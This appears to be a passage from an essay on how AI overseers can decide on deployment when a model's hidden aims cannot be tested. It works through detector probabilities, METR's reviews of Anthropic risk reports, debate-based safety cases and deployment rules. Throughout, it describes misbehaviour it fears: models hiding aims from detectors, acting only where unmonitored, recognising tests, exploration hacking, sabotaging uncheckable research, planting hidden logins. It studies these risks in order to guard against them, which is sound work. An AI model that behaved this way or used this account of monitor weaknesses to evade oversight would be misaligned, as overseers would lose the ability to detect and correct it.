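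An overseer could ask the code-writing model about the security hole in twenty different wordings, but a human simulator could pass this test by giving the same false answer every time. Contradictory answers would also be harder to interpret than in chess, where the rules guarantee that both boards have the same value. The model's internal state may change with the wording, and a model made of thousands of separate rules might treat the function as unsafe after one question and as safe after another, so both reports could be accurate. Contradictory reports prove an error only when both are about something that stays fixed, such as node 7's value on one stored input.

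## How should an overseer act on a claim that cannot be tested?

An overseer eventually has to decide whether to deploy the code-writing model, even if neither debate nor consistency checks can show what it believes or wants. The overseer can make that decision without settling those questions. People buy fire insurance without knowing whether their house will burn down, because a rough probability and an idea of the loss are enough. An overseer can reason the same way about a hidden aim, up to a point.

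### A decision with numbers

Suppose a company's safety team thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden aim. Deploying the model would bring a benefit B if it has no such aim, and a loss L, 49 times as large, if it does. Deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of the aim is below B/(B + L), which here is 1/50, or 2%. The 5% estimate is above that threshold, so the team needs more evidence before it can deploy.

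The team has a detector that raises a false alarm on 5% of models without such an aim. Among 10,000 comparable models, 500 would have the aim and 9,500 would not. If the detector catches 80% of real cases, it gives a clean result to 100 of the 500 and to 9,025 of the 9,500. A clean result then lowers the probability of the aim from 5% to 100/9,125, or about 1.1%, and the team can deploy. If the detector catches only 10%, it gives a clean result to 450 of the 500, and the probability falls only to 4.7%.

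| Share of real cases the detector catches | Probability of the aim after a clean result | Probability of the aim after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 63% | 2.0% | 40% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 5% (no better than its false alarms) | 5% | 5% |

A clean result justifies deployment only if the detector catches more than about 63% of real cases. Nobody can measure that rate, because researchers can count misses only in models where they planted the aim themselves.

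The team could still decide by averaging its guesses about the rate. If it gives equal weight to 80% and 10%, the average is 45%, and a clean result lowers the probability to 3.0%, which is too high. Putting 70% of the weight on the 80% figure gives 2.2%, which is still too high, but putting 80% of the weight on it gives 1.8%, which is low enough. This small change in weighting reverses the decision, and the team has little evidence for either weighting. Running the same detector again doesn't help if it consistently misses this kind of aim.

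The other inputs are guesses too. A colleague who starts from a probability of 1% would deploy without any test, while one who starts from 20% would want a detector that catches at least 92% of real cases. If the harm were 1,000 times the benefit, the team would need a detector that catches 98%, even starting from its estimate of 5%.

If "the model has a dangerous hidden aim" is neither true nor false, then 5% is not the probability of anything. The team can avoid this problem by asking about the behaviour it fears, such as whether the model will plant a hidden login in the company's code within a year. The model will either do that or not, whatever an aim turns out to be, and the harm depends on the behaviour. But the team would then need evidence that its detector, which researchers built to find aims, predicts hidden logins.

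### Treating alarms and clean results differently

One response is to treat an alarm as a reason for caution and a clean result as weak reassurance. In the example, the probability after an alarm is far above 2% whether the detector catches 80% of real cases or 10%, so the team can act on the alarm without knowing the detection rate. The team would not have deployed the model without a test, so the alarm mainly affects the team's next steps, such as restricting earlier versions or opening an investigation.

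The objection is that a company that trains many models would often hold back a harmless one, since 475 of every 875 alarms are false even at the 80% rate. The company may be tempted to retrain a model until the alarm stops. Retraining could remove the aim, but it could also teach the model to hide it, and the detector would give a clean result in both cases. The team's earlier estimate of the detection rate would no longer apply after retraining.

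Overseers already face this uncertainty about clean results. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questions how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the institute's tests. If so, a clean result from the same monitor is weaker evidence than it used to be.

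### Evidence that outsiders can understand

An overseer who finds a probe reading convincing may still be unable to stop a deployment, because executives, regulators or rival companies have to agree. A safety researcher argued in a 2025 forum post that evidence of scheming will probably have to be behavioural to persuade such people. If a probe for deceptive reasoning fires more often than expected when researchers tempt a model to misbehave, most outsiders can't judge whether the probe detects deception or something else. They would need far less explanation to understand a recording of the model planting a hidden login.

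Recent events fit this argument. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

Other researchers replied that studying a model's internals can lead to behavioural evidence. When a probe fires, they can investigate until they either find inputs that make the model visibly misbehave or learn that the alarm was false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that nobody has caught a model in the middle of a deceitful thought in a realistic setting, and that dealing with the risk will require seeing inside models much more clearly.

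An overseer should not require behavioural proof before taking any precaution. Suppose the team investigates every alarm and finds such proof for one in four of the dangerous models and none of the harmless ones. After an alarm at the 80% rate and a search that finds nothing, the probability of a dangerous aim is still 39%. A company that deployed the model because nobody had caught it misbehaving would be accepting a risk almost twenty times its own limit. Behavioural evidence is a sensible standard for persuading others, but an overseer who can act alone should act on much less evidence.

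Outsiders also need to see the evidence. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their judgements. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible and notes that METR left its prompts and code out of its own report on one of the incidents.

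Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

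### Relying on limited capability

A hidden aim does harm only if the model can act on it successfully. If there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous aim, and a 1% chance that a model with such an aim could carry it out, the chance of disaster is 0.05%. An overseer can reach this low estimate without being able to detect aims or settling what an aim is. Abilities are also easier to test than aims, since developers can give a model hard tasks and see whether it fails.

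However, a failure shows inability only if the model was trying, and the tasks may be too easy to reveal its limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen it misread subtle instructions and make poor choices about what to measure. METR also said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

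### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer argues when it cannot test the claim that matters most. The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that it used only internally. Anthropic defends eight claims about misalignment, using verbal probabilities such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

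Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Several later claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe form of misalignment that affects most of what they do, partly because its assessments have found none. That is good evidence only if the assessments would have detected such misalignment. The claim about covert capabilities therefore has the same role as the detection rate in the worked example. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that it might be wrong about its models' covert capabilities.

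Anthropic also argues that it would probably catch a model attempting harm, because the model would probably have to try several times, some of the attempts would be monitored, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would step in. If the monitors have a 20% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, they have an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts. At 2% per attempt, the chance is 18%. If a model acted only where it wasn't monitored, the monitors would miss every attempt, however many it made.

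In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

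These judgements are consistent, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of catastrophe, whatever its aims. But an overseer who reads only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily conclude that somebody had checked the models' aims. METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and they didn't change any conclusion while it reviewed their text.

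The capability argument has been getting weaker. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. By August 2026, Anthropic was calling the risk "low", though its two reports define the risk somewhat differently. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research, although METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

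### Making single errors cheap

Overseers could also arrange a model's work so that no single mistake matters much and training corrects bad tendencies before they add up. In 2025, Buhl and other researchers at UK AISI sketched a safety case for this approach, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their model helps an AI company with research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

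They call a setting *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. What matters is the most harm that one decision could do, together with how many decisions the model makes before the next round of training. The company trains the model through debate, continues that training during deployment, and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
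2. When they play that well, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate at or below ε during deployment.
4. The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

If the model takes 1,000 actions between resets and ε is 1%, about ten of them will be wrong. That is tolerable if an escape from the data centre would take 200 bad actions, but not if one would be enough.

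None of the four claims is about a hidden aim. Buhl and colleagues think they don't need to define scheming or look for it, as long as they can show that the model did not pass up reward during training. A debater might, for example, avoid a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it, which is called *exploration hacking*. One proposed check is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, the extra training has not found a much better strategy, which is evidence against exploration hacking.

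This replaces a vague question with a clearer one that may be just as hard to answer. A model that held back in the original training could hold back in the extra training too. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they expect that it will require new methods for looking inside the model. So the case still depends on the claim that the model had no better strategy that it chose not to try, which is a claim about its internals.

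Buhl and colleagues' other assumptions are also demanding. The debate protocol has to defeat obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can feasibly locate, and human judgements have to reward correct answers reliably enough. They propose repeating the debate about the finished paper several times and using the paper only if it passes every time. This catches careless mistakes, but not a false assumption that fools the judge every time. They do not think this sketch can support a strong argument for alignment yet, though they are hopeful that better techniques will change this.

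### Research that neither experiment nor proof can check

The model in this sketch would answer conceptual questions about AI research as well as empirical ones. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why that is a problem by sorting research according to how people evaluate it:

- In *number-go-up* research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved, such as a program's speed.
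- In *normal science*, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is right.
- In *conceptual research*, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people mostly have to think about whether the work is right. Philosophy and futurism are typical examples.

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. Much alignment research is normal science, but whether a probe reading amounts to a belief is partly a conceptual question. If an AI system wrote a persuasive paper on that question, its overseers could not run an experiment to decide whether to accept it.

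Overseers could evaluate the paper itself, with help from AI systems. Carlsmith questions how far such help can go, and finds it hard to imagine it enabling average crowd workers to judge new work in string theory. Or overseers could evaluate the process that produced the paper, by finding out how well the AI system performs on research they can check and whether it is likely to perform as well on research they can't. Christiano called this kind of transfer "dicey".

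Scheming raises the standard that either method has to meet. A scheming system might do honest work where people can check it and sabotage the rest, or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith recommends first automating research that people can check, then using a great deal of it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. That order seems sensible, but researchers would still have to test the improved methods mainly on questions whose answers they can establish. They would therefore be relying on transfer again, though perhaps with better grounds.

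### Deployment rules that leave the internals aside

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that understanding a model's internals should not be the decisive condition for using it. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how the surgeon thinks, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw permission. Understanding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it. One clinical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

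They propose six conditions for deployment in sensitive fields:

- The permission covers a specific use, not the model in general.
- Somebody independent can check the outputs.
- Somebody monitors failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- The people affected can get reasons and appeal.
- The operator has set out in advance what would lead it to restrict or withdraw the system.

Each of the six conditions scores 1 or 0, and the deployment's overall score is the lowest of them, so excellent monitoring can't make up for the lack of an appeal. A pass only allows an institution to consider the deployment. Without knowing what the code-writing model believes, the company could let it work only on internal tools, require tests and human review for every change, put one manager in charge, and withdraw the model after any unexplained security hole.

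The comparison with surgeons has limits. A bad surgeon harms patients one at a time and the hospital can see the results, but a hidden login may cause no visible harm until someone uses it, and withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Exams also reveal less about a model that recognises them. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, where chance is 0.5 and people scored 0.92. They propose using several kinds of evaluators and reporting disagreements instead of averaging them away. This helps if the evaluators have different blind spots, but not if a failure looks normal to all of them.

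Their conditions are better suited to decisions about credit or medical care, where harm usually appears case by case, than to a model that writes its own developer's security software. Even in medicine, practice falls short of them. One review found that only 9.0% of the documents it examined for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

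### What happens as capability grows

| Response | What it depends on | Effect of greater capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat clean results as weak reassurance | A detector that catches real cases more often than it raises false alarms | Models may learn to avoid alarms, which leaves overseers with little more than their prior |
| Require behavioural evidence | A situation in which the model shows its aim and researchers can record it | A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them |
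| Rely on limited capability | Harmful tasks that the model cannot do | The argument expires, perhaps before the tests show it |
| Make single errors cheap | Limits on what one decision can do, and a judge who rewards correct answers | One output may do more damage, and judges find it harder to tell which answers are correct |
| Set rules that leave internals aside | Failures that people notice in time to reverse | People may fail to recognise a failure, or recognise it too late |

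UK AISI suggests combining independent arguments, since several flawed ones may together make a decent case. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong once in a thousand cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can recognise every test and fool every monitor, and this would defeat all three arguments, then they all fail at least 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often. Greater capability makes such a shared cause of failure more likely, so arguments that were nearly independent for a weak model may not be for a strong one.

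METR's review relies most on the capability argument, which is also the one certain to stop holding if models keep improving. Overseers may get little warning. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its assessment, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems may start to speed up their own development. A developer that relies on limited capability should therefore state in advance which test result would invalidate the argument and what evidence must replace it before the next deployment. If the developer doesn't have that evidence when the result arrives, it should not deploy, because the 5% prior is still above the 2% threshold.
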